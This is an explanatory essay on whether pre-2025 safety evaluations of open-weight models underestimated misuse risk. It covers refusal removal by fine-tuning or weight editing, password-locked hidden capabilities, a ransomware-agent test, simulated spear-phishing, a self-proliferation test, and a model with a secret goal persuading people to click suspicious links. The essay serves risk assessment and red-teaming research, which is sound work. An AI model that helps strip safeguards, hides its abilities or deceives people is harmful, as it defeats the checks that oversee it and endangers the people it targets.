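# Did safety tests before 2025 underestimate open-weight AI models?

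## What would a complete test of released weights include?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what text the model produces from a given input. Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model over the internet. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model closely, and a hospital or small firm can adapt one and run it without sending data to anyone. Someone who wants help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack can also adapt and run one.

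Before 2025, developers and outside researchers assessed several open-weight models for this danger and judged that the models added little to it. Critics reply that many of the tests examined the models only as released. In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this the "one key flaw" of earlier assessments, including Meta's of Llama 3. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what a test of released weights should measure.

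### From pretraining to publication

A developer builds a chat model in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm feeds the model trillions of words and gradually adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Most of what the model can later produce about chemistry, software or law comes from this stage. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite several studies that support this, and add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. In the next stage, chat tuning, the developer trains the model on good answers to questions and instructions, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text. Refusal training, usually part of the same stage, rewards the model for declining harmful requests.

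The public receives the refusal-trained version. A developer can also make a helpful-only version, which does not refuse, and use it to measure the model's ability separately from its tendency to refuse. The two versions share nearly all their knowledge, because refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to requests and removes little of what it learned in pretraining.

On a closed service, refusals are one barrier among several. The developer can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and withdraw the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reversed an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast that episode with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than three million times a month and which OpenAI cannot recall. *On the Societal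 Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had already listed the developer's inability to recall a model or monitor its use among the properties that set open models apart. A user who runs the weights on a private machine can also leave out the filters.

A model keeps its trained refusals when its weights are released, but they are easy to train away. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, anyone can undo current fine-tuning safeguards within minutes, using a few dozen training examples. The difference between open and closed models is one of degree. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some closed developers sell fine-tuning, which can also weaken refusals, and that companies hosting open models could do some monitoring.

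### Three ways a test can read low

Elicitation means using prompting, tools or training to get a model to perform as well as it can. When testers do little of it, a low score has three possible explanations, and each needs a different remedy.

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so a grader who counts refusals as failures can mistake unwillingness for inability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes software built to separate the two. It defines the safety gap as the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards. Usable capability is estimated by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by the share of related but harmless questions it answers correctly. This estimate is crude because it assumes the model would answer the requests it declines about as well as those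 it accepts, but it shows that a knowledgeable model can score near zero through refusals alone.

A model may also fail to show an ability it has because the prompt was poor or the tools were missing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *exhibiting* a capability from *possessing* it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the answer. Such a prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, for example, but could not include a French dictionary. Much of the shortfall has causes other than wording, such as the lack of a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. These let it act as an agent that can run a program, read the error message and try again. The UK AI Security Institute counts scaffolds among the standard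 means of elicitation, along with setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work. In the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, the European Commission also asks signatories to consider the software into which others may build a model and the computing power available when it runs.

The number of attempts also matters. Evaluators report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. An attacker benefits from repeated attempts only where success is easy to recognise. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise that a player solves by finding a hidden string, the string confirms the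 solution. Someone with twenty candidate laboratory protocols would have to try them at the bench to find out whether any of them worked.

Finally, the model may lack a skill that further training could add. Malicious fine-tuning means training released weights further to remove refusals, improve a dangerous skill, or both. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of possessing a capability excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, although users with access to the weights could exploit them. The definition suits a closed service, where most users can only write prompts, but it is too narrow for released weights.

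Bringing out a hidden ability is hard to distinguish from teaching a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks that call for a long written answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the performance, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a large improvement after very little training comes from an ability already in the weights. But Greenblatt and colleagues had planted the hidden abilities themselves, and they concede that with ordinary models it is not always clear whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or teaches it again. An attacker can use the ability either way, but the difference matters to a tester because teaching a skill usually costs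 more than unlocking one, which limits who can do it.

### The best score an attacker can afford

All three explanations fit into one formal statement. Let m stand for a modification in the broadest sense: a prompt, a tool, a scaffold, a round of fine-tuning, or any combination of these. Let S(m) be the model's expected score on a task after modification m, and S(none) its score as released. An attacker has a budget B with three parts: money, skill and time. The attainable score is then

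A(B) = the maximum of S(m) over every m whose cost fits within B.

Making no changes fits within any budget, so "none" is always in the set, and A(B) can't be lower than S(none). A test of the released version measures S(none), but the risk of publishing depends on A(B). Apart from chance variation between runs, testing only the released version can therefore err only by underestimating A(B).

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states the same principle, that assessors should track the "upper envelope of what the weights make possible". The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights. The idea is older than most of the tests in dispute. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and its definition of a dual-use foundation model, as quoted by the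 US standards agency NIST, covers a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous levels of performance. Developers of advanced models have accepted a similar principle for their own systems. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation, meaning evaluation that does not underestimate a model, among the features that their safety policies share.

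A complete test would specify which kind of attacker its budget represents. Tse and colleagues describe four tiers: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals), skilled developers with one machine and public fine-tuning tools, professional teams, and actors with resources close to the original developer's. Attackers in one tier can also benefit from work done in another, because once a professional team removes a model's safeguards and posts the result, an ordinary user only has to download it.

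This example, with invented numbers, shows how the parts of a complete test fit together. A tester has 100 laboratory problems, and the model declines some of them because they sound dangerous. The tester wants to guard against an attacker with $20,000, one competent machine-learning engineer and three months.

| What the tester runs (invented figures) | Cost | Problems solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
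| Released version, plain prompt, one attempt | none | 18 |
| Refusals removed | $200 | 30 |
| Refusals removed, search tool and scaffold added | $3,000 | 45 |
| The same, plus training on the subject | $15,000 | 55 |
| The same, with a hundred times as much training | $1.5 million | 70 |

The released score is 18 and the attainable score is 55. The score of 70 is relevant to a government but not to this attacker. Of the 37-point difference, refusals account for 12 points, tools for 15 and training for 10, but this split depends on the order in which the changes are made. A search tool might help a trained model more than an untrained one, so training first and adding tools afterwards could divide the 37 points differently. For the same reason, the gains that separate studies report for different methods cannot simply be added together.

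No one can compute A(B) exactly. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in learning rate, number of steps and algorithm, and that trying every variant would be impractical; an attacker can also prune the model or merge it with another. In practice, testers try a handful of modifications and report the best result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do (2024)* concludes that evaluations yield lower bounds, which show that precautions must go further but not how far. A tester's best result is an upper bound on the attacker's only if the tester searched at least as well as the attacker will, so Tse and colleagues' statement that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" is too generous as a general rule.

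Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets this same condition. A team of 100 full-time contractors can plausibly stand in for the pool of lone terrorists, since it has more people and most of them are more skilled, but no team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community over the following years. As researchers publish better scaffolds and training methods, S(m) rises for the same weights and the same budget. A closed developer can repeat its tests and restrict the model if the results get worse, whereas the publisher of open weights can repeat the tests but can't control copies already in circulation.

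A complete test is an ideal that testers can only approximate. It would start from a helpful-only version, add the tools and scaffolds that the chosen attacker could obtain, allow as many attempts as that attacker could check, and include fine-tuning for the dangerous skill. It would also state the budget for each step and leave a margin for later methods. Few developers have reported much of this. When Casper and colleagues did their survey, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release.

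### Scores and verdicts

Critics of the early tests claim both that the scores were too low and that the verdict "low risk" was wrong, and people easily confuse the two claims. In the invented example, the test reported a score of 18 when the model could reach 55. If biologists agree that a model becomes dangerous at 80 problems, the verdict still holds, because 55 is also below 80. If the threshold is 50, the verdict is wrong. Showing that a test missed something is enough to prove that the score was too low, but proving the verdict wrong also requires a danger threshold and a reason to believe the model crossed it.

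A complete test must also specify whether its verdict describes absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the harm that people could do with the model, regardless of what else they could use. Marginal risk is the harm that the model adds beyond what already exists. Kapoor and colleagues, who made marginal risk central to the debate, measure it against closed models and older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps: identifying the threat and the attacker, describing the risk that exists without open models, describing existing defences, showing what open models add, assessing how easily defenders could respond, and stating the uncertainties. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to demonstrate added risk. A study that fails to demonstrate added risk also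 does not show that a model is safe.

A model that fails a test of absolute risk can still pass one of marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. Suppose an older open-weight model scores 52 on the invented test after the same modifications. The new release, at 55, is above the danger line of 50 but adds only three points for this attacker. The comparison works only if testers treat both models alike. If they had modified the new model but left the old one at its released score of 20, they would have reported an increase of 35 points.

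Judging each release by the margin has a weakness. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound across releases even when each looks acceptable by itself. In the example, ten more releases, each three points better than the last, would raise the attainable score from 55 to 85, past even the more lenient danger line. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

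### Proxy benchmarks and uplift studies

The invented test also assumed, as most real tests do, that the ability to solve laboratory problems is evidence of the ability to cause harm. A proxy benchmark is a set of harmless questions whose score stands in for a dangerous ability that testers cannot measure directly. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They would prefer realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts, but they know of no such collection, and publishing one could be a security risk.

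Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. To measure it, researchers give two comparable groups the same task, or a safe imitation of it, let one group use the model while limiting the other to the usual resources, and compare the results. Uplift studies and question-and-answer tests can disagree in either direction. A model may answer textbook questions well but be of little use to a novice who asks the wrong things, cannot spot a wrong answer, or lacks the practical skill or materials for the work. A model that does badly on a narrow set of questions may still help a patient user in ways that nobody thought to test.

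Official danger thresholds tend to refer to uplift. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, requires meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats, while the benchmarks that Wallace and colleagues ran are mostly harmless proxies. Judging whether a model crosses the threshold therefore means extrapolating from its scores, which can go wrong even when the elicitation was excellent. Uplift studies require less extrapolation, but they take much more time and many more people, and they can still suffer from poor elicitation. If the participants receive the refusal-trained version with no tools, the study measures how much that version helps them, and an attacker who modifies the weights first may get much more help.

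## What did the assessments before 2025 test?

Meta's assessment of its Llama 3 models, which it released in July 2024 in sizes of up to 405 billion parameters, is the best documented of the early assessments. Meta ran an uplift study on chemical and biological weapons, another on hacking, and automated tests in which the models attacked computers or tried to deceive simulated people. Each test left something out, but the omissions varied, and several tests did much more than count how often a chat model refused dangerous questions. Other developers published less, and some reported no tests of dangerous abilities in their models' accompanying papers.

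### Planning an attack with and without Llama 3

For the chemical and biological study, Meta asked teams of two to spend six hours writing a fictitious operational plan for an attack. Members of low-skill teams had no formal training in relevant fields, while those on moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams could use only the internet, and the other teams could also use Llama 3 in either its 70-billion-parameter (70B) or 405-billion-parameter (405B) size.

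Meta gave the model tools to search the web, read PDF files, run Python code and query the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. The model could also retrieve passages from hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. The complaint that early testers gave models few tools therefore does not apply to this study, although Meta mentions no scaffold that would have let the model carry out a long task by itself.

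Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored four stages of the attack in each plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. To limit bias and disagreement, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts score separately, see how the others scored and then revise. It then pooled the scores into one total. Teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better than teams with only the internet. The result was the same when Meta analysed the two model sizes separately, and when it split the chemical scenarios from the biological ones. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

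In its paper's section on the study, Meta does not state whether it had removed the model's refusals. This is the most important gap in the record, because if the teams had the refusal-trained version, the null result may partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of useful knowledge. Meta used models without the usual safeguards in some of its cyber tests, so it could have done the same here, but that does not show which version the planning teams received. Meta also reports no fine-tuning on biology or chemistry.

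A written plan is only a proxy for an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence on AI and biological weapons, notes that access to knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm. A team with an excellent plan could still fail in the lab. Even if Meta had found that Llama 3 improved the plans, the improvement might not have carried over to real attacks.

### Hacking with and without Llama 3

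*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's cyber tests of the same models in much more detail. For the uplift study, Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine with the help of a search engine. After a short break, each spent another hour on a different machine with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B.

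The researchers divided each break-in into four phases: finding the machine's services, identifying a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control. The model was not connected to the practice machines, so volunteers copied text between the chat window and their terminals. They received no guidance on how much to use the model. A reviewer later used their terminal records to correct the completion times they had reported.

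The novices completed 32 phases in total without the model and 39 with it, or 22 per cent more. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, was 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts. No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour. When novices reached the same phase in both hours, they finished it about nine minutes faster on average with the model, and 22 of the 31 felt they had learned faster or more efficiently.

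These figures are hard to interpret because everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. The researchers randomly assigned which machine each volunteer attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the two should roughly cancel out. But volunteers may have done better in the second hour because they had practised, which would exaggerate the model's contribution. Other problems would make it look smaller. Some sessions overran into scheduled meetings, and one volunteer reported waiting for the model to finish long answers so that the observers would have the complete text. Letting half the volunteers use the model first would have separated its effect from that of practice. Wan and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the novices' gain came from the model, from chance or from bias in the design.

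The volunteers were also an unusual sample, because the "novices" were full-time Meta employees who already knew how to use a Linux terminal. Less skilled users might benefit more from a model that explains the basics, or might be unable to act on its advice at all. Both machines also came from the easiest categories on the training site.

The researchers call the model version "unmoderated" but do not say whether they mean one trained not to refuse or the ordinary chat model running without Meta's separate filters. In the phishing test described below, they use the clearer term "helpful-only".

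### Effects too small for the studies to detect

Neither uplift study found a significant difference, but that does not show that Llama 3 gave no help. How much we can conclude from each result depends on the study's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 per cent.

A rough calculation shows how little the hacking study could exclude. Suppose that the completed phases behave like independent counts. The ratio of the novices' two totals is 39/32, or 1.22, and the standard error of its logarithm is

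√(1/39 + 1/32) ≈ 0.24.

This gives the ratio a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.76 to 1.95. The results are therefore compatible with the model reducing the number of phases novices complete by a quarter, or nearly doubling it. On the same assumption, the model would have had to raise the novices' total from 32 phases to about 60 for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant effect.

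The assumption is crude, because each volunteer could contribute several phases and had to finish the earlier ones before trying the later ones. But the researchers reached a similar view, writing in their summary of the study's limitations that "only large effect sizes can be detected". They say a shortage of volunteers, supervisors and accounts on the training site left them with a smaller sample than they wanted.

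For the chemical and biological study, Meta ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, and reported that its sample was large enough. But it did not publish the number of teams, their scores or the smallest effect that the sample was meant to detect. "Large enough" has no fixed meaning without that last figure. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, at the usual significance level and 80 per cent power, the number of teams needed in each group is approximately

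n = 16/d²,

where d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations of the plans' scores. An effect of one standard deviation, which is large, requires 16 teams in each group. An effect of half a standard deviation requires 64 in each, or 256 people in all. A power analysis could have endorsed either design, depending on the effect that Meta had in mind.

Halving the number of teams in each comparison increases the smallest detectable effect by about 40 per cent. The separate null results for each model size and each type of weapon are therefore weaker evidence than the overall result, because each uses only part of the sample.

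Small samples were normal at the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* calls the methods of published biological red-team studies "nascent", and two of the larger studies it lists, which tested other models, had 45 and 100 participants. Low statistical power doesn't support the critics either. The novices' 22 per cent gain could have come from a useful model, practice or luck, and a larger study might have found no effect.

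### Llama 3 as an autonomous attacker

Meta's ransomware test had no human participants. Wan and colleagues gave a model control of a Linux machine and told it to attack a Windows server they had left vulnerable. For 100 rounds, the model issued a command, software ran it, and the output became the model's next prompt. The prompt included a short list of leaked passwords, one of which worked. The researchers tried three versions of the initial instructions and kept the most successful.

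The researchers completed 85 runs, including 23 with Llama 3 405B and 20 with Llama 3 70B. The rest used OpenAI's closed GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2 72B. All four models could scan the network and identify running services. The Llama models sometimes found weaknesses but could not exploit them, and no model completed any of the tasks the researchers rated most serious. Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes moved files across the network, a later stage of an attack.

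By the pass@k formula, a model that succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts would still fail all 23 runs about 31 per cent of the time, so zero successes does not show that the chance of success is zero. How the runs failed is better evidence than the count, because in most of them the models did not get past the early stages.

The researchers acknowledged that they used no advanced prompting, such as asking the model to reason step by step or plan before acting. They wrote that malicious users might do better by putting more time into prompts, fine-tuning the model, adding document retrieval or using an agent framework. The loop that passed commands back and forth was a very basic scaffold that let the model act as an agent but gave it no help with planning, remembering or checking its work. Even so, the researchers rated the risk of successful autonomous attacks as low and judged that attackers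 were unlikely to deploy working agents based on Llama 3. Their runs support that judgement for the agent they built, but they offered no evidence that it holds for attackers who take the steps they listed.

In a related test, models had to exploit flaws in very small programs. Llama 3 405B came first, 22 per cent ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers used a plain prompt with no worked examples or tools, though they acknowledged that Naptime, a scaffold built by Google researchers, had greatly improved other models' scores on an earlier version of the benchmark. They named better scaffolds and fine-tuning as ways to improve models' performance in future evaluations.

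### A helpful-only model in the phishing test

Spear-phishing uses messages tailored to one person to trick them into, for example, opening a malicious attachment or revealing a secret. Wan and colleagues tested it with helpful-only versions of Llama 3 so that they would not confuse what the model could do with how well its safety training worked. Critics later gave the same reason for using such versions.

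One language model invented the victims' profiles, and another played the victims. A judge model then rated 250 conversations for each attacking model. As a check, four people rated ten conversations per model from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model had produced them. They gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, 1.53. The human and automated ratings correlated strongly, at 0.89. According to Meta's own account, the judge model counted 24 per cent of the 70B model's attempts as successful, but only 14 per cent of the larger 405B model's.

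From these scores the researchers concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to be more dangerous for phishing than models people could already use, which is a judgment about marginal risk. They mention removing refusals only for Llama 3, so refusals may have lowered the other models' scores. That would strengthen their conclusion in the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, which scored higher than Llama 3 anyway. It would not do so for Mixtral, whose low score might be partly due to refusals. The simulated victims are a bigger source of uncertainty, since the researchers warn that real people may behave differently.

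### What Meta and Google disclosed about Llama 2 and Gemma 2

Meta gave much less detail about its tests of the previous generation. According to *Llama 2* (2023), more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, tried to provoke harmful output from the models. Meta also tested specifically whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It described these tests in one sentence, which says that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated", and gave no method, model version or score.

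Meta described at length how it tested the chat models' behaviour. Raters judged the responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and Meta reported what share broke its safety rules. For the smallest model, the number of successful attacks per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. These figures show that the refusals improved, but they have little bearing on what someone could do with the weights, especially as Meta also released the pretrained models, which had no refusal training. Meta advised developers to add their own protections to those models.

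Google tested more kinds of dangerous ability in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports tests of hacking, finding flaws in code, knowledge about weapons, persuasion and self-proliferation, an AI agent's ability to copy itself to other machines and acquire the resources to keep running. Google ran these tests on the instruction-tuned (chat) versions and reports no fine-tuning to remove refusals or improve dangerous skills.

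In the hacking tests, Gemma 2 27B solved 34 of 76 capture-the-flag challenges in a public set, 1 of 13 in an internal set and none of 13 in a harder test. Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62, 4 and none. Google left out the public challenges that need internet access for security reasons.

The self-proliferation test measured partial progress, so it showed differences between models that the final pass rate would have missed. Gemma 2 27B completed none of the ten challenges from start to finish, and neither did Gemini 1.5 Pro or the older Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Gemma 2 failed even to install a Bitcoin wallet, but it completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps, compared with 25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google also estimated how much information an expert would have to supply for each model to complete all the tasks. Gemma 2 would need slightly more than Gemini 1.5 Pro and slightly less than Gemini 1.0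 Ultra.

Google tested persuasion on human participants, whereas Meta had used simulated victims. In one experiment, the model had a secret goal and persuaded 34 per cent of participants to click a suspicious link and 11 per cent to run unexplained code. Google attributes some of this success to people's trust in a research platform, and found no significant difference between the model and Google's Gemini models.

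The biological and chemical assessment was the weakest part. Google asked the models multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical hazards and reported only that their knowledge was "low", without giving a score. Dombrowski and colleagues observe that models rarely refuse the harmless multiple-choice questions in a similar public benchmark, so refusals probably distorted Google's test less than they would distort an uplift study. The test's main weakness is that a model can recognise the right answer among four without being able to plan an experiment or find the mistake in one. Google used the same kind of test on the next generation of models, and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) again reports low knowledge.

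Google based its verdict both on these scores and on the argument that the release would have a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and more powerful open models already existed. Better elicitation of Gemma 2 would not by itself refute this argument, since the same methods would presumably improve the larger models too. But the argument relies on whoever tested those larger models to have measured the absolute danger. Meta's phishing verdict also relied on a comparison with other companies' models. If several developers each judge a release by comparison with the others' models, their verdicts depend mostly on the few tests of absolute ability, and an error in one of those tests affects more than one verdict.

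### What other developers disclosed

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the share of unsafe responses by the team's mid-2024 models to risky prompts in several languages. For the largest chat model, the share was zero on illegal behaviour, about 2.4 per cent on fraud, 2.5 per cent on privacy and 23 per cent on pornography. Mixtral 8x22B did worse on the same prompts in every category, with 6.9 per cent on illegal behaviour and 15 per cent on privacy. The tests measured willingness to respond unsafely, and none of the four categories covered weapons.

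The team's next report, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), has even less on the subject. It covers general knowledge, mathematics, programming, languages and long documents, and its only result labelled "Safety" belongs to a reward model, an auxiliary model that scores responses during training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists many benchmarks of reading, mathematics and code for its base and chat models, but none of safety or dangerous ability. Yet both reports describe models that were strong for their time. Alibaba reported that its 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on several important benchmarks, and DeepSeek described the base version of V3 as the strongest open-source model.

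Some evidence about these families came from Meta, a competitor, which ran Qwen2 72B in its ransomware and phishing tests and Mixtral in the phishing test. Qwen2 came close to GPT-4 Turbo at phishing. In the ransomware tests, it got little further than reconnaissance, as did the other models. Neither Meta's comparisons nor Alibaba's measured how much Mixtral could help with a biological or chemical attack.

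Llama 3 and Gemma 2 came with explicit safety judgements that later work can confirm or overturn. The reports on Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 contain no such judgements, although their developers may have run tests they didn't publish. For those two models, the question is what the missing assessment would have found.

### How accurately critics describe the record

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI surveyed developers' disclosures in 2025 as background to their own tests. They concluded that leading developers of open-weight models did not appear to run rigorous safety evaluations and, when they did test, did not appear to apply the pressure an attacker would. Their account is broadly fair, but some of the details are wrong.

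Meta described how it assessed Llama 3 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including the teams, scenarios, tools and scoring, and it stated the outcome. It withheld the sample size and the scores, so nobody outside Meta can check how strong the null result is. Dombrowski and colleagues write that Meta reports having assessed Llama models for these threats but does not report the methods or the results. That criticism is too broad for Llama 3, but it may better fit the 2025 Meta publication they cite.

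They add that, to their knowledge, Meta ran these weapons assessments without trying to remove the model's safeguards. Meta's account of the Llama 3 chemical and biological study neither confirms nor rules this out. Their broader statement about developers is not true of Meta's phishing test, which used helpful-only models, and may not be true of the hacking and ransomware tests, depending on what "unmoderated" means.

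The survey overstates the safety testing in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 report. It describes a brief evaluation on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, but those are the categories in the earlier Qwen2 report. The survey found no safety evaluations in the reports on any DeepSeek model, which is consistent with the benchmark lists for V3.

Wallace and colleagues write more broadly that developers of recent open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. Refusal rates do make up much of what both companies published. Meta's Llama 3 red team also concentrated on attacks through prompts, which it considered more realistic, and reported no attacks on the weights. But both companies measured dangerous abilities as well, and Meta did so partly with a helpful-only model. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that neither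 company reported fine-tuning its model before release to make it better at a dangerous task.

The table sets out the tests one by one. "None reported" means that the developer mentioned none.

| Assessment | Model version | Fine-tuning | Tools | Prompting effort | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, chemical and biological uplift | 70B and 405B; refusals not mentioned | None reported | Web search, document retrieval, code execution | Participants' own prompts | Teams of two; number not published | No significant uplift |
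| Llama 3, hacking uplift | "Unmoderated" 405B | None reported | Chat window only; participants also had a search engine | Participants' own prompts, no guidance | 62 Meta employees | Novices 22% more phases, experts 6% fewer; neither significant |
| Llama 3, ransomware | "Unmoderated" 405B; 70B version not specified | None | Command line in a simple loop | Best of three instructions; no advanced prompting | None; 43 Llama runs | Scanned networks; all exploits failed |
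| Llama 3, flaws in small programs | Instruction-tuned | None reported | None | Plain prompt, no examples | None | 405B 22% ahead of GPT-4 Turbo |
| Llama 3, spear-phishing | Helpful-only | None reported for phishing skill | None reported | Instructions to build rapport and persuade | Simulated victims; four human raters | 405B rated 2.62 of 5, below GPT-4 Turbo |
| Llama 2, weapons | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Marginal"; no figures |
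| Llama 2, rule-breaking responses | Refusal-trained | None reported | None reported | About 2,000 adversarial prompts | Human raters | Low share of violations |
| Gemma 2, hacking | Instruction-tuned 27B | None reported | Simulated server, no internet | Not described | None | 34 of 76, 1 of 13 and 0 of 13 solved |
| Gemma 2, self-proliferation | Instruction-tuned 27B | None reported | Not described | Not described | None | 0 of 10 completed; 22 of 45 steps |
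| Gemma 2, weapons knowledge | Instruction-tuned | None reported | None reported | Multiple-choice questions | None | "Low"; no score |
| Qwen2, unsafe responses | Refusal-trained 72B | None reported | None reported | Risky prompts in several languages | None reported | 0 to 23% unsafe, by category |
| Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | No dangerous-capability test reported | – | – | – | – | No published verdict |

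## How much did refusals hide?

Refusals are easier to measure than anything else the early tests left out, because a researcher can test the same model with and without them. Dombrowski and colleagues did this for eleven chat models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, six from Meta's Llama 3 family and five from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They included Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta assessed in 2024.

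### Knowledge multiplied by willingness

The researchers estimated a model's usable dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (*a*) by its compliance with openly harmful requests (*c*). They measured compliance using 1,111 requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. One language model wrote the requests, a second discarded those it classed as safe, and a third judged whether each response complied.

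Llama 3.1 405B answered 85 per cent of the biology questions correctly but complied with only 3 per cent of the harmful biology requests, so it scored 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After the researchers removed its refusals, it still answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly but complied with 80 per cent of the harmful requests, which raised its score to 0.68. The safety gap is the difference, 0.65. Its score also rose from about 0.04 to 0.64 in chemistry and from 0.03 to 0.54 in computer security.

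This table gives the biology results, with scores calculated from the rounded figures that Dombrowski and colleagues published. They removed refusals by editing the weights directly, except in the smallest Qwen model and the largest Llama model. Direct editing did not work on those two, so their figures come from fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance without refusals | Score as released | Score without refusals |
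|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.83 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
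| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Dombrowski and colleagues describe most of the released Llama models as scoring below 0.05 and name Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.15, as the exception. Llama 3.1 70B, which they left out of their charts, is a larger exception at 0.32, and every released Qwen model complied with at least a fifth of the harmful biology requests. By this measure, refusals therefore hid very different amounts: about 96 per cent of what Llama 3.1 405B could do, 60 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, and only 16 per cent for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The smallest Qwen model refused so little to begin with that the fine-tuning only damaged it and lowered its score.

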